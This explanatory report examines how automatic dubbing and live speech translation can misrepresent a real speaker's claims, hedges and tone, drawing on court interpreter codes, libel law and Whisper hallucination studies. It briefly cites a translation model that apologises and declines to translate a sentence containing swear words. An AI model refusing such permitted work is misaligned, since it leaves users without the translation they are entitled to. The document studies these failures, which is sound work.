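# Fidelity and uncertainty disclosure when AI systems voice a real person's words

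## How a machine comes to speak for a real person

Speech translation turns what a person says into text or speech in another language. Interpreters and dubbing studios did this work for most of its history. Software now does it for ordinary videos, work meetings and phone calls, often in a synthetic voice that resembles the speaker's own. The translation keeps the first person, so when a listener hears "I think", the "I" is the speaker, even though the speaker never said those words and may not know the language.

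In this report, the source is what the person originally said, and the target is the translated wording. The two terms also refer to the languages themselves. A rendering is the translated version, spoken or written, that an audience receives as the speaker's words. Its fidelity is how well it preserves what the speaker claimed, how firmly they claimed it, and their tone.

Consumer dubbing tools are recent. Subtitles have to be read, and studio dubbing costs too much for creators who upload a video every week. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining auto dubbing*, dates the first tool for such creators to March 2022, when an in-house Google incubator released Aloud, which could dub only into Spanish and Portuguese. Spotify piloted translated podcasts in September 2023, and the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs released a dubbing tool for more than 20 languages a couple of weeks later. YouTube formally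 launched its own version in December 2024, and Meta added translation for Reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2025.

### The chain from one voice to another

Automatic dubbing uses machines to produce a translated voice track for recorded speech. The usual design is a cascade of separate components, each working on the output of the one before. Amazon researchers described such a system in January 2020, and according to Rijo, commercial products still follow the same sequence. The researchers divided the system into four components and split timing between two of them, but the process is easier to follow with timing as a separate step.

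The first step is speech recognition, which turns a sound recording into a transcript. The software has to know which language it is transcribing, and on YouTube the language the creator declares guides that choice. Google warns creators in its help page *Use automatic dubbing* that a wrong setting can produce a mistranslated dub. Accents, dialects and background noise also cause errors, as do people talking over one another, which makes it harder for the system to work out who said what. An ordinary transcript also leaves out pauses, stress and tone of voice.

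Translation turns the transcript into text in the target language. Google lists proper nouns, idioms and jargon as weak points. YouTube's product lead for dubbing, Buddhika Kottahachchi, concedes that the company's models are also "usually playing catch-up" with slang (reported in PPC Land, 2026).

A dubbed sentence has to last about as long as the original. So the timing step takes the translated text and the start, end and rhythm of the source speech, and returns text of a suitable length, divided to match that speech. Amazon's researchers built a translation model that could aim for a preferred length from the start.

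Synthesis turns this text into audio, stretching or compressing each utterance to fit its time slot. Early YouTube dubs used stock voices. Other systems use voice cloning, synthesising speech that sounds like a particular person. Some also copy features of the original speech's prosody (its pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses).

Mixing then combines the new voice with background sound that the software has separated from the original track. A lip-sync stage can follow, redrawing the speaker's mouth to match the new words.

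Suppose a doctor in a video says of a new treatment, "Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes" ("I think this might help some patients"). "Creo que" presents the claim as an opinion, "podría" makes the benefit a possibility, and "algunos" restricts it to some patients. The first two are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim. YouTube dubs Spanish into English, so the sentence could pass through every step below.

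| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What could go wrong with the doctor's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The doctor's recorded voice | Spanish text | "Podría" (might) becomes "podrá" (will be able to), a difference of one short vowel |
| Translation | Spanish text | English text | "Creo que" disappears, leaving "This might help some patients" |
| Timing | English text and the timing of the Spanish | English text that fits the slot | The English is shorter than the Spanish, and a padded version gains a word: "might really help" |
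| Synthesis | Fitted text and a voice to use | English speech | Heavy stress on "some" implies that other patients will not benefit |
| Mixing | English speech and background sound | The finished track | Music covers the opening "I think" |
| Lip sync (optional) | The finished track and the picture | An altered picture | The doctor's mouth appears to form the wrong English words |

In a simple cascade, errors pass from one component to the next without any record of uncertainty. Suppose the recogniser scores "podría" and "podrá" as almost equally likely and passes on "podrá". The translation component receives a grammatical Spanish sentence with no sign of the near tie, and the better it translates, the more exactly it reproduces the mistake. Engineers can address this by passing along several candidate transcripts with their scores, but this makes the system more complicated.

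Small error rates also add up. If recognition, translation and timing each left 95 in 100 sentences intact, and their errors were independent, about 86 would still be intact after all three. These rates are hypothetical, and real ones vary with the language, the recording and what counts as damage.

### Systems that go from speech to speech

An end-to-end model replaces the cascade's separate components with a single trained system that turns speech in one language into speech in another. Developers may still use transcripts to train the model, or have it produce text as a by-product, but its output, unlike a cascade's, does not depend on a finished transcript.

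An end-to-end model has access to everything in the recording. If the doctor pauses before "podría", or says it with a doubtful rise in pitch, a plain transcript loses that information, while an end-to-end model can in principle carry it into the English. But its errors are harder to trace. If a cascade produces "this will be able to help some patients", an engineer can open the transcript, find "podrá" instead of "podría", and know that recognition failed. With an end-to-end model, the engineer has only the Spanish and English audio, with no text in between to show whether the model misrecognised the word or mistranslated it. Running a separate recogniser over both recordings helps, but that recogniser makes its own errors.

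The contrast is less sharp in products than in theory. YouTube's Expressive Speech takes pitch, intonation and energy from the original and applies them to the dub, so a system built around a transcript can still carry tone separately. Companies also do not always disclose which design they use. In June 2026 Google announced a model that generates translated speech continuously and preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, but it did not specify in the announcement, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, whether the model writes a transcript internally. OpenAI's translation model gives users live transcripts alongside the translated voice, but this does not reveal its design, because a system can produce text alongside speech without using that text to generate the speech.

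### Dubs, live translation and translated text

Automatic dubbing works on a finished recording, so the system has the whole video available before it produces a word. A creator can listen to the dub, read its transcript and withhold it. On YouTube, however, the creator cannot edit an automatic dub, and Google may regenerate dubs over time to improve them. The English version of the doctor's Spanish sentence could therefore change months later.

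Live speech translation happens while the person is still talking, usually a few seconds behind. Google describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between waiting for more context, which improves quality, and translating immediately, which keeps pace with the speaker. If the doctor says "a los pacientes, perdón, a algunos pacientes" ("patients, sorry, some patients"), a dubbing system can account for the correction before it produces any audio. A live system may already have said "patients", in which case the listener depends on it to translate the correction too.

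Dubbing and live translation are becoming harder to tell apart. In September 2026 YouTube announced real-time auto-dubbing for live broadcasts (Qureshi, 2026, *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades*). Vimeo has demonstrated the reverse, using a live model to translate a recorded video as it plays. Fidelity depends on how much of the speech the system has received before it produces a translation, and on whether anyone can check the result before an audience hears it.

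A machine translation can appear as text under a person's name, without a synthetic voice. YouTube generates translated titles and descriptions for a creator's video when the creator supplies none. Translated captions of speech are another case. Such text can lose a hedge or gain a claim just as a dub can, so findings about written translation also apply to the wording of a spoken translation, though they have little bearing on stress or tone of voice.

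### Who uses these systems

The clearest audience figure comes from YouTube, which opened auto dubbing to everyone in February 2026, in 27 languages. According to its announcement, *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of auto-dubbed content in December 2025. In May, YouTube (2026) repeated the figure and added that millions of channels were using the feature. The present audience is probably larger, since the count predates the general opening, but Rijo notes that nobody has independently audited YouTube's adoption figures. Kottahachchi puts the average viewing time of a dubbed version at roughly 75% of the original's, which suggests that most of these viewers watch more than a few seconds.

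YouTube dubs English videos into 20 languages, but it dubs videos in most of those languages only into English. For example, it dubs Thai and Turkish speakers into English but not into any other language.

Google's live translation changed quickly over 2026. Before Gemini 3.5 Live Translate was released in June, the company's video-meeting service, Google Meet, handled five languages and translated only to and from English. The June model covers more than 70 languages and went to developers, selected business customers and users of the Google Translate app. In October, Google (2026) extended translation in Meet to 63 languages, with automatic detection of the spoken language. A successor, Gemini 4 Live Translate, began to reach Google Translate and Meet on December 2, according to McNeal's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (2026). The Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch reported that the delay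 in Meet falls to under two seconds (*Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮*, 2026). Other things being equal, a shorter delay gives the model less of the sentence to work from.

OpenAI sells live translation to developers, who build it into their own products. In May 2026 it introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate, which accepts more than 70 input languages and translates into 13 (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). The model costs $0.034 a minute, or about two dollars an hour. Deutsche Telekom has been testing it for customer support, where a caller may never learn which company's model produced the voice.

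Meta's product goes furthest in making the translation look and sound like the speaker. It imitates the sound and tone of the creator's voice, and the creator can choose to have the lips match as well (Meta, 2025). In 2025 Meta added Hindi and Portuguese to English and Spanish, and by July 2026 Instagram supported 14 languages, including German. Three weeks later, German-language news outlets were explaining to puzzled readers why influencers around the world suddenly spoke German. News.at's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026) described the realism as sometimes astonishing, though it could also seem strange.

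### Why the listener rarely notices a mistake

Listeners have to compare a translation with the source to catch a mistranslation, but they usually rely on translation because they don't understand the source language. YouTube tries to play the original track for viewers who understand its language and the dub for those who don't. When this works, the dub's audience is the people least able to check it.

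Corbett (2026) reported in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* that many users outside English-speaking countries have complained that YouTube's dubs are badly translated and poorly voiced. The loudest objections seem to come from people who know English well and wanted the original. These complaints cannot show how often dubs go wrong. But they come disproportionately from people who could compare the two versions, so a lack of complaints from other viewers is weak evidence that a dub is accurate.

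Almost anyone will notice a mangled name or a sentence that makes no sense. The errors in the doctor's sentence are harder to notice because "This will help some patients" is fluent, plausible English that suits the subject of the video. Nothing in it prompts the listener to wonder whether the doctor was less sure.

When people listen to a human interpreter, they hear a second voice and know that someone is relaying the speaker's words. A cloned voice removes that clue, and matching the speaker's lips to the new audio removes the visible mismatch that reveals an ordinary dub. Corbett suggests that some viewers have heard automatic dubs without realising it.

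The companies label their output. YouTube marks videos as "auto-dubbed" in the description, and translated Reels carry a notice that Meta AI translated them, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026) advised readers to look for beneath the profile name. Google adds an inaudible watermark to the audio from its live model so that software can identify it as machine-made. All of these marks concern where the audio came from. A viewer who reads the label knows that a machine translated the doctor but cannot tell that "might" became "will". When YouTube launched the feature, it cautioned that the translation might be off or that the dubbed voice might not accurately represent the speaker, but this general caution applies equally to every sentence in every video.

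The speaker is often no better able to object. In Google Meet, each participant turns on translation individually (Steele, 2026, *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*), so a colleague can listen to the doctor in English while the doctor hears only the original conversation. YouTube creators can read the transcript of a dub before publishing it, but that gives a creator who speaks only English little help with a dub in Telugu.

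## What a faithful rendering owes the speaker and the listener

Human interpreters also work between people who often cannot check the translation, such as a judge who speaks no Spanish and a witness who speaks no English. Courts and professional associations have written rules for interpreters, and those rules are a reasonable starting point for judging a machine that does similar work.

### The rules for human interpreters

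Interpreters speak in the first person, as if they were the speaker. In an example from guidance by the NLADA, an American association for legal aid and public defence, a litigant denies having signed a contract, and the interpreter says "I never signed a contract", not "he never signed a contract". When interpreters need to speak for themselves, they switch to the third person ("the interpreter asks the witness to repeat the date") so that everyone in the room knows whose words they are hearing.

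The Washington Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility for Judiciary Interpreters* requires interpreters to give the "closest natural equivalent" of the message without adding, omitting or explaining anything. This duty covers rambling or obscene answers, false starts and apparent misstatements. The Texas Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators' *Code of Ethics* also requires members to convey hedges. Jurors use all of this to decide whom to believe. A witness who says "I think it was, no, it was the red car" has given weaker evidence than one who says "It was the red car", so an interpreter who cleans up the first answer makes the testimony seem stronger than it was.

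Neither code asks for a word-for-word version, and the Washington courts call literal interpretation inappropriate when it distorts the meaning. They also want interpreters to convey a speaker's tone without acting out the emotion. The Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) gives the example of a weeping witness. An interpreter who wept too might appear to mock the witness, and the judge and jury can see the witness's feelings for themselves, so a sad tone of voice is enough. The second reason is weaker for a dub, which usually replaces the original voice.

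The codes have rules for when interpreters mishear, fail to understand or make mistakes. TAJIT members must ask for clarification rather than guess, and must correct any error for the record as soon as possible. In Nevada, an interpreter with any reservation about doing the job competently must tell the court immediately. When YouTube regenerates a dub, it could also correct a wrong "will" to "might", but a viewer who watched the earlier version would have no reason to return and find out.

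Washington courts discourage interpreters from interpreting a recording, such as an emergency call, on the spot, and prefer a transcript and written translation prepared in advance. If a judge orders an interpreter to do it anyway, the interpreter must state on the record that they cannot guarantee the interpretation's accuracy. A cascade for automatic dubbing partly follows the courts' preferred method, because it produces a transcript and a translation first. But often no competent person has compared the translation with the transcript, and viewers can't tell from the finished track where the recording was hard to make out.

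Conference interpreters have more freedom. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, unlike court interpreters, they adopt the speaker's delivery, tone and convictions, and they often make "necessary adjustments to the speech". The 2018 version of the *Code of professional ethics* of AIIC, the International Association of Conference Interpreters, had no clause on accuracy or on interpreting in the first person. It dealt with secrecy, competence and the working conditions that make accurate work possible, such as documents in advance, a direct view of the speaker, and a colleague ready to take over in the booth. The EU institutions accredit their interpreters through stringent procedures, yet when they broadcast or publish recorded interpretation, they must attach a disclaimer that it is not an authentic reproduction of the discussions, according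 to the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Legislation, standards and ethics*.

Viezzi (2020), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, compared more than 20 documents from courts, health services and professional associations, and found that, despite these differences, all of them treat accuracy as fundamental and prohibit additions, omissions and distortions. Viezzi also thinks the concept is fuzzy. Californian guidance treats "yes, I did" as an inaccurate version of "yes" because it adds information, but it is hard to say what information it adds. Because translation changes every word, a ban on adding and omitting can't be applied without some account of what the speaker was using the original words to do.

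### Whose words the listener hears

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday idea of a speaker into separate roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words express. A press secretary who reads out a statement is its animator. A speechwriter may be its author, but the president is its principal, and people will blame the president if it turns out to be false. The president's commitment is what people can fairly hold him or her to because of the statement.

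The doctor from the Spanish video fills all of these roles when saying "Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes" ("I think this might help some patients"). With a human interpreter, the doctor remains the principal, while the interpreter produces the sounds and chooses the English words. Interpreting in the first person keeps the commitment with the doctor. García-Beyaert and colleagues (2015) list it among the techniques that let people stay responsible for their own side of an interpreted conversation. Korp Edwards (2012), in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III*, written for an American association of court interpreters, explains the first-person rule partly as a way of making clear when interpreters are speaking for themselves.

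In a dub with a cloned voice, software chooses the English words and produces the sounds, but the listener seems to hear the doctor doing both. The software has no position on the treatment, so the doctor is the only one whose position the words could express. The doctor therefore becomes committed to sentences that the doctor neither wrote nor spoke.

However, listeners do not take every feature of such a track as a fact about the doctor. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *Quotations as demonstrations* (1990) that to quote people is to show what they did, much as someone might show a friend how a colleague limps. The friend knows that the uneven step is part of the demonstration and that the shoes and carpet are not. Similarly, a storyteller may reproduce the content of a remark but not the accent, or the anger but only roughly the words, and the audience works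 out which parts to attribute to the original speaker. This is why an English novelist can quote a Russian character in English without implying that the character spoke English.

On this account, a voiced translation of the doctor depicts what the doctor claimed and how firmly. The English words are only the means of showing this, at least for a listener who knows the track is dubbed. Whether the track also depicts the doctor's manner depends on how it sounds. A listener can tell that a flat stock voice reveals little about the doctor's mood, but if a cloned voice sighs before "might", the listener will reasonably conclude that the doctor sighed. A company that copies more of how the speaker sounds therefore has more to get right, because listeners will treat more of what they hear as evidence about the speaker.

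### When new wording changes the statement

American courts have had to decide how far a writer can change someone's words and still present them as a quotation. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm for libel over quotations in *The New Yorker* and a later book, several of which did not match her tape recordings. Two lower courts dismissed the case before trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991).

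Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax made a quotation false. The court disagreed, because reporters have to edit speech to make it readable and some of a speaker's meaning depends on emphasis that print does not show. It held that deliberately altering a speaker's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if the alteration produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed", including meaning conveyed by the manner of expression.

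Three passages show how the test works. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he took a family name because "it sounded better". On tape, he said he "just liked" it, and the court found the difference immaterial. She also quoted him predicting that people would call him the greatest analyst who ever lived. On tape, he said that psychoanalysis "stands or falls with me now" and that no other analyst shared his position. The court found neither the substance of the quotation nor its arrogant tone in the recordings, and considered the difference material. In a third passage, another man asks Masson to keep silent because it is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson says "he had the wrong man". Masson did say those words, but Malcolm had cut the man's offer of a chance for Masson to save face and perhaps get his job back. The cut made Masson seem to be refusing to behave honourably, and the court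 found that difference material too.

The lower courts had protected quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. The Supreme Court rejected this standard for quotations because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. This reasoning bears directly on translation. Translators cannot avoid interpreting, but a defensible reading of the Spanish is not enough if it settles something the doctor left open and presents the answer as the doctor's.

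Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, wanted a stricter rule. He argued that a writer who knowingly attributes words to someone who did not say them has told a knowing falsehood, and that a writer who is unsure can leave out the quotation marks. Applied literally, this rule would condemn every translation. But audio can do the equivalent of leaving out quotation marks by having a narrator with a different voice say, "The doctor thinks this might help some patients." The result would be duller, but listeners would not mistake the narrator's wording for the doctor's.

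*Masson* is more useful here as a test of meaning than for predicting who would win a lawsuit. It concerned defamation of a public figure, who has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* records that a later jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the required recklessness. A speech recogniser's error on a vowel is not deliberate either. The comparison below considers only whether possible versions of the doctor's sentence materially change its meaning.

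| English rendering | Difference from the Spanish | Material change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe this could help certain patients" | Other words for the same opinion, possibility and limit | No |
| "This might help some patients" | No longer presented as an opinion | Usually not, but yes if the doctor was contrasting a personal view with official advice |
| "This might really help some patients" | Suggests a larger benefit | Probably |
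| "I think this might help patients" | No longer limited to some patients | Probably, since others may now expect a benefit |
| "This will help some patients" | A possibility has become a prediction | Yes |

The last row is the clearest example because the doctor's commitment has changed. If the treatment turns out to help nobody, a doctor who said "will" was wrong, while a doctor who said "might" only mentioned a possibility that did not come about. This difference in what the doctor can be blamed for exists whether or not a listener notices the verb.

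### The speaker's doubt and the system's doubt

When a doctor says "creo que" ("I think") or "podría" ("could") about a treatment, the words express the doctor's uncertainty, and a faithful rendering keeps it. A translation system can also be uncertain about what the doctor said or how to put it in English. That uncertainty is not part of the doctor's message, but the listener needs to know about it when it affects something important.

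A speaker's certainty about a statement can differ from the system's certainty about what was said. A doctor may state a dose confidently while a passing lorry drowns out the number, or may hedge every sentence in a quiet room, in clear Spanish that is easy to transcribe.

Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 55% to "podría" and 45% to "podrá". These percentages describe uncertainty about which word the doctor said, not about how well the treatment works. A system that combined the two readings into "this will probably help some patients" would turn its uncertainty about the word into a medical opinion that the doctor didn't express under either reading.

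Choosing the weaker word whenever there is doubt is not a safe policy, because a hedge the speaker didn't use is as much an addition as an invented fact. If the doctor said "this will interact with your blood-pressure tablets", changing "will" to "might" could lead a patient to ignore the warning. It also makes a plain-spoken doctor seem evasive.

A system could instead keep its best guess and announce the doubt aloud, as human interpreters do. Viezzi cites an example from the standards of an American council for health-care interpreters, in which the interpreter tells everyone present, "I, the interpreter, did not understand", and then asks for an explanation. The method depends on the listeners hearing a second person, whose voice they already know and can connect with this "I".

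The same method fails in a cloned voice. If the English track says "I'm not sure about that last part" and sounds exactly like the doctor, the listener would reasonably think the doctor is unsure. In Goffman's terms, the voice identifies the doctor as the principal, even though the message is about the system's own state. Switching to the third person hardly helps, because "the interpreter is unsure of the next word" now sounds like the doctor commenting on an interpreter. With matching lip movements, the listener would even see the doctor say it. Uncertainty in the system's output has to be disclosed through something nobody would attribute to the speaker, such as a clearly different voice or text on the screen.

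Viewers can also mistake a note about the recording for a comment on the speaker's claim. If the word "uncertain" appears on screen beside "this might help some patients", they could think it refers to the treatment. "The recording is unclear here" is better because it identifies what is in doubt.

### Closeness to the source and adaptation to the audience

Translators have long disagreed about whether to stay close to the source's wording or to aim for the same effect on the new audience as the original had on its own. Court codes already contain a compromise in the phrase "closest natural equivalent", which the Washington courts use. Viezzi traces the phrase to the translation theorist Eugene Nida, who developed the idea in 1964 to get away from literalism. Viezzi objects that it seems to imply a single best translation for every sentence, and prefers the novelist and semiotician Umberto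 Eco's description of translating as saying almost the same thing.

Listeners have good reason to want a rendering adapted to their language and culture. The American Translators Association (2020) defines a faithful translation as one that conveys the intended message with the same emotional impact on the audience. A Canadian code for sign language interpreters, the *Code of Ethics & Guidelines for Professional Conduct*, counts adaptation to the target language and culture as part of fidelity. Adaptation also benefits speakers. A doctor who is fluent and reassuring in Spanish should not sound stiff and slightly strange because the English follows Spanish word order.

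Courts put more weight on closeness because they want people who need an interpreter to have neither a disadvantage nor an advantage over everyone else. If a lawyer's question would confuse an ordinary English speaker, the interpreted question should be just as confusing. The Iowa Legislature (2024) publishes a rule that interpreters keep the speaker's level of language even if the listener does not fully understand it. Californian guidance, which Viezzi criticises for seeming to neglect communication, prohibits interpreters from converting measurements or currencies.

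That prohibition would be a poor rule for a cooking video. If a Spanish chef says "200 grados", meaning Celsius, and an American viewer with a Fahrenheit oven hears "200 degrees", the viewer's cake will be raw. "About 400 degrees" would work for that viewer but not for an English-speaking viewer in Dublin, where ovens use Celsius, and it replaces the chef's number. "200 degrees Celsius" adds a word but leaves the instruction unchanged, because the chef's original audience already understood that he meant Celsius.

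Other helpful additions are harder to defend, because a description can be true and still misreport what someone said. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indirect quotation* gives an example used by philosophers who study reported speech: Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it does not follow that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves. Suppose the doctor mentions "el Clínic", a hospital in Barcelona, and the dub expands it to "Barcelona's leading hospital". Foreign viewers may find this useful, but the dub presents a ranking of the city's hospitals as the doctor's own public statement.

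Machines also have less information about the listener than a community interpreter, who can see that a patient looks lost and ask the doctor to explain. Automatic dubbing produces one English track for viewers whose needs differ. This favours adapting the form of a sentence as much as natural English requires without changing the speaker's claims, firmness or attitude. Background information can go in a caption that viewers will not attribute to the speaker.

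### Hard cases

Idioms cause little trouble under this rule. If the doctor says that recovery "no es coser y cantar", a literal dub would be "recovery is not sewing and singing". "It's no walk in the park" keeps the meaning and the informality. "It isn't easy" is less vivid but still accurate. "It's a nightmare" is also idiomatic, but it's wrong because it makes recovery sound much worse than the doctor did.

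Insults need the same attention to strength, and the temptation to tone them down is greater. In Nevada, an interpreter must interpret a defendant's shouted obscenities for the whole court, even when this damages the defence. Under an Australian code that Viezzi discusses, interpreters must not soften or strengthen what people say. Dictionary equivalents are unreliable for insults because the same word can vary in force. In Mexico, "cabrón" can be a serious insult or an affectionate greeting between friends, and an English obscenity that suits the insult would make the greeting sound hostile. A faithful rendering has to match how offensive the word was in that conversation.

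Authorities disagree about slips of the tongue. Court interpreters must reproduce apparent misstatements, whereas the Supreme Court in *Masson* accepted that a journalist might correct an obvious one, such as one name said in place of another, to preserve the intended meaning. Suppose the doctor says "50 milligrams" while the slide shows 5. Unlike a journalist, a dubbing system cannot call the doctor to check, and if it changes the number to match the slide, it may be repeating a mistake in the slide. The court rule is better here, so the system should say 50 and tell the viewer, without using the doctor's voice, that the slide shows a different figure. A dub can often drop hesitations and repeated words from a lecture without changing what the lecturer is committed to, but in testimony or a tense interview they may be the most revealing part of an answer.

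A translation that improves a speaker's style can easily remove deliberate vagueness. A minister says "Se cometieron errores", which means "Mistakes were made" and does not say who made them. A system that favours direct English might produce "We made mistakes". That is a better sentence by most standards of style, but it is a confession, which the minister chose to avoid. It also denies listeners the chance to notice the evasion. Washington's interpreters have to preserve ambiguities for this reason, among others, and *Masson*'s rejection of "rational interpretation" supports the same approach.

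Sometimes the target language makes it difficult to leave a question open. The Spanish sentence "Mi colega lleva años usándolo" does not specify whether the colleague is a man or a woman. Neither does the English "My colleague has been using it for years", but the next sentence may need a pronoun. The system can then use "they" or repeat "my colleague" rather than guess between "he" and "she".

The English sentence "The patient recovered" does not indicate how the speaker knows, but the usual Turkish past-tense endings force a choice. "İyileşti" means the speaker vouches for the recovery, while "iyileşmiş" means the speaker heard about it or inferred it. Either ending may add something an English-speaking doctor never said, whether a claim to knowledge or a "reportedly". An interpreter in court could ask the doctor, or request the judge's permission to explain the problem. A system working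 on a finished recording has to look for evidence elsewhere in the video and, if it finds none, choose an ending and disclose that the choice was its own.

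## Statements the speaker never made

Turkish grammar can force a translator to add information about how the speaker knows something, but grammar doesn't require most of what machines add. A speech recogniser can produce a whole sentence during a pause in speech, and a translation model can insert a country or an accusation that is nowhere in the source. Engineers usually call this hallucination, but "added content" is a plainer name for material in a rendering that has no basis in the source. A system can also misreport someone with hardly any extra words, by attaching an action to the wrong person, replacing one name with another, or dropping a "not".

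### Sentences from silence

The best-documented case is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. It covers 99 languages, and its licence allows commercial use. One version, large-v3, had about 4.6 million downloads a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Whisper's faults can also spread, because other developers train their own recognisers on its transcripts.

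In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. They came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, while correctly transcribed speech stayed much the same. So the researchers ran each recording twice, picked out transcripts that differed by several words between runs and were longer than the human transcript, and checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

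The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, which makes the additions harder to spot. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper got most of it right and then added a recipe, with a large mixing bowl in the first run and an egg wash in the second. Another speaker, retelling a story, said that a girl called her dad to bring little Fluffy down from a tree. Whisper added, "That's my daughter." The researchers classed 38% of the inventions as harmful, including descriptions of violence, made-up relatives and illnesses, and website addresses.

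The 1.4% could be too high for ordinary speech, because inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia. It could also be too low, because comparing two runs misses any invention that comes out the same both times. The figure is also a rate per recording, and the recordings averaged only ten seconds. Longer recordings give more chances for inventions. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one of them, a woman describes her mother's death, and the transcript includes the invented line "My wife, whom I loved so much."

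### Why music and pauses cause trouble

Zolkepli traces the fault to Whisper's decoder, which produces the text by predicting each word from the audio and the words it has already produced. When the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder relies mainly on what usually comes next in the training text, and it produces a fluent sentence.

Much of that training text seems to have come from video subtitles. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech or music, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Some credited a subtitling community. A presenter might well say "thanks for watching" over closing music, so a viewer who heard it in a dub would have no reason to suspect that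 the presenter never said it.

The same researchers took 80 clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. The share of transcripts containing looping text or a known stock phrase rose from 0.3% with one second of added sound to 44.5% with 30 seconds. This is worrying for videos that open with music or leave long gaps between remarks.

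Published hallucination rates for Whisper on audio without speech vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, but produced something, if only a full stop, for every clip. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs containing only punctuation, whereas *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any transcript that isn't empty. The choice of audio also matters. Zolkepli got words from 97.0% of 600 music clips, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% on their own set of non-speech recordings. These percentages don't mean that Whisper invents something in most of what people say.

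Real videos fall somewhere between silence and clean speech, so a test on clean recordings can make the problem of invented words look negligible. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for two clear signs of invention: the same piece of text at least six times in a row, or words where a separate detector found no voice. At least one of these signs appeared in 54.7% of clips from a noisy collection of YouTube audio, but in only 0.05% of clips from parliamentary recordings. The rate was 0.41% in another collection of YouTube audio and podcasts, whose compilers had cut the clips to the speech.

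Newer speech recognisers also produce text from noise. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

### Removing inventions without removing speech

The simplest protection is a voice detector that passes on only the parts of a recording that contain speech. In one of Barański and colleagues' tests, a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. Deleting stock phrases from the finished transcript also helps, but a filter that removed every "thank you" would remove the real ones too.

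Retraining the recogniser has a similar drawback. Zolkepli measured a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio. It produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also recovered just 41.1% of stock phrases present in the audio, against 69.8% for the original model, and output nothing for 58.0% of clips containing repeated speech. The training had made the model less likely to output text of any kind, which misreports speakers in a different way, by omitting things they did say.

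Zolkepli's remedy was to train the model on both silence and recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the stock phrases, so that it had to tell the two apart. The best version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings with no voice in them.

Word error rate, the usual accuracy score for speech recognition, barely reflects invented statements. It is the number of words the recogniser substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In a 500-word talk, an invented "That's my daughter" counts as three insertions and raises the rate by 0.6 percentage points, the same as mishearing "a" as "the" three times. For this reason, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, recommend reporting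 a hallucination rate alongside word error rate.

Once the invented sentence "That's my daughter" is in a cascade's transcript, a good translation will include it and still match the transcript. Only a comparison with the audio can reveal the error.

### Four kinds of added content in translation

Translation models also add content that isn't in the source. In older systems, these additions were often easy to recognise as faults because they were repeated or garbled words. Many newer systems use large language models, which are general-purpose models that generate fluent text. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg warn in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* that these models carry a higher risk of added content.

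In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) examined such additions at Language Weaver, the commercial translation business where they work. They sorted the additions into four kinds, building on earlier classifications.

| Kind | What the output contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The same words or symbols over and over | "Aspetta, aspetta, aspetta…" (Italian for "wait") |
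| Detached | Fluent text with little or nothing from the source | An apology for declining to translate a sentence with swear words in it |
| Partially detached | A translation plus a chunk that the source lacks | "Certainly!" and an introduction, followed by the Italian translation |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with one or a few plausible extra words | "Its" missile programme becomes North Korea's |

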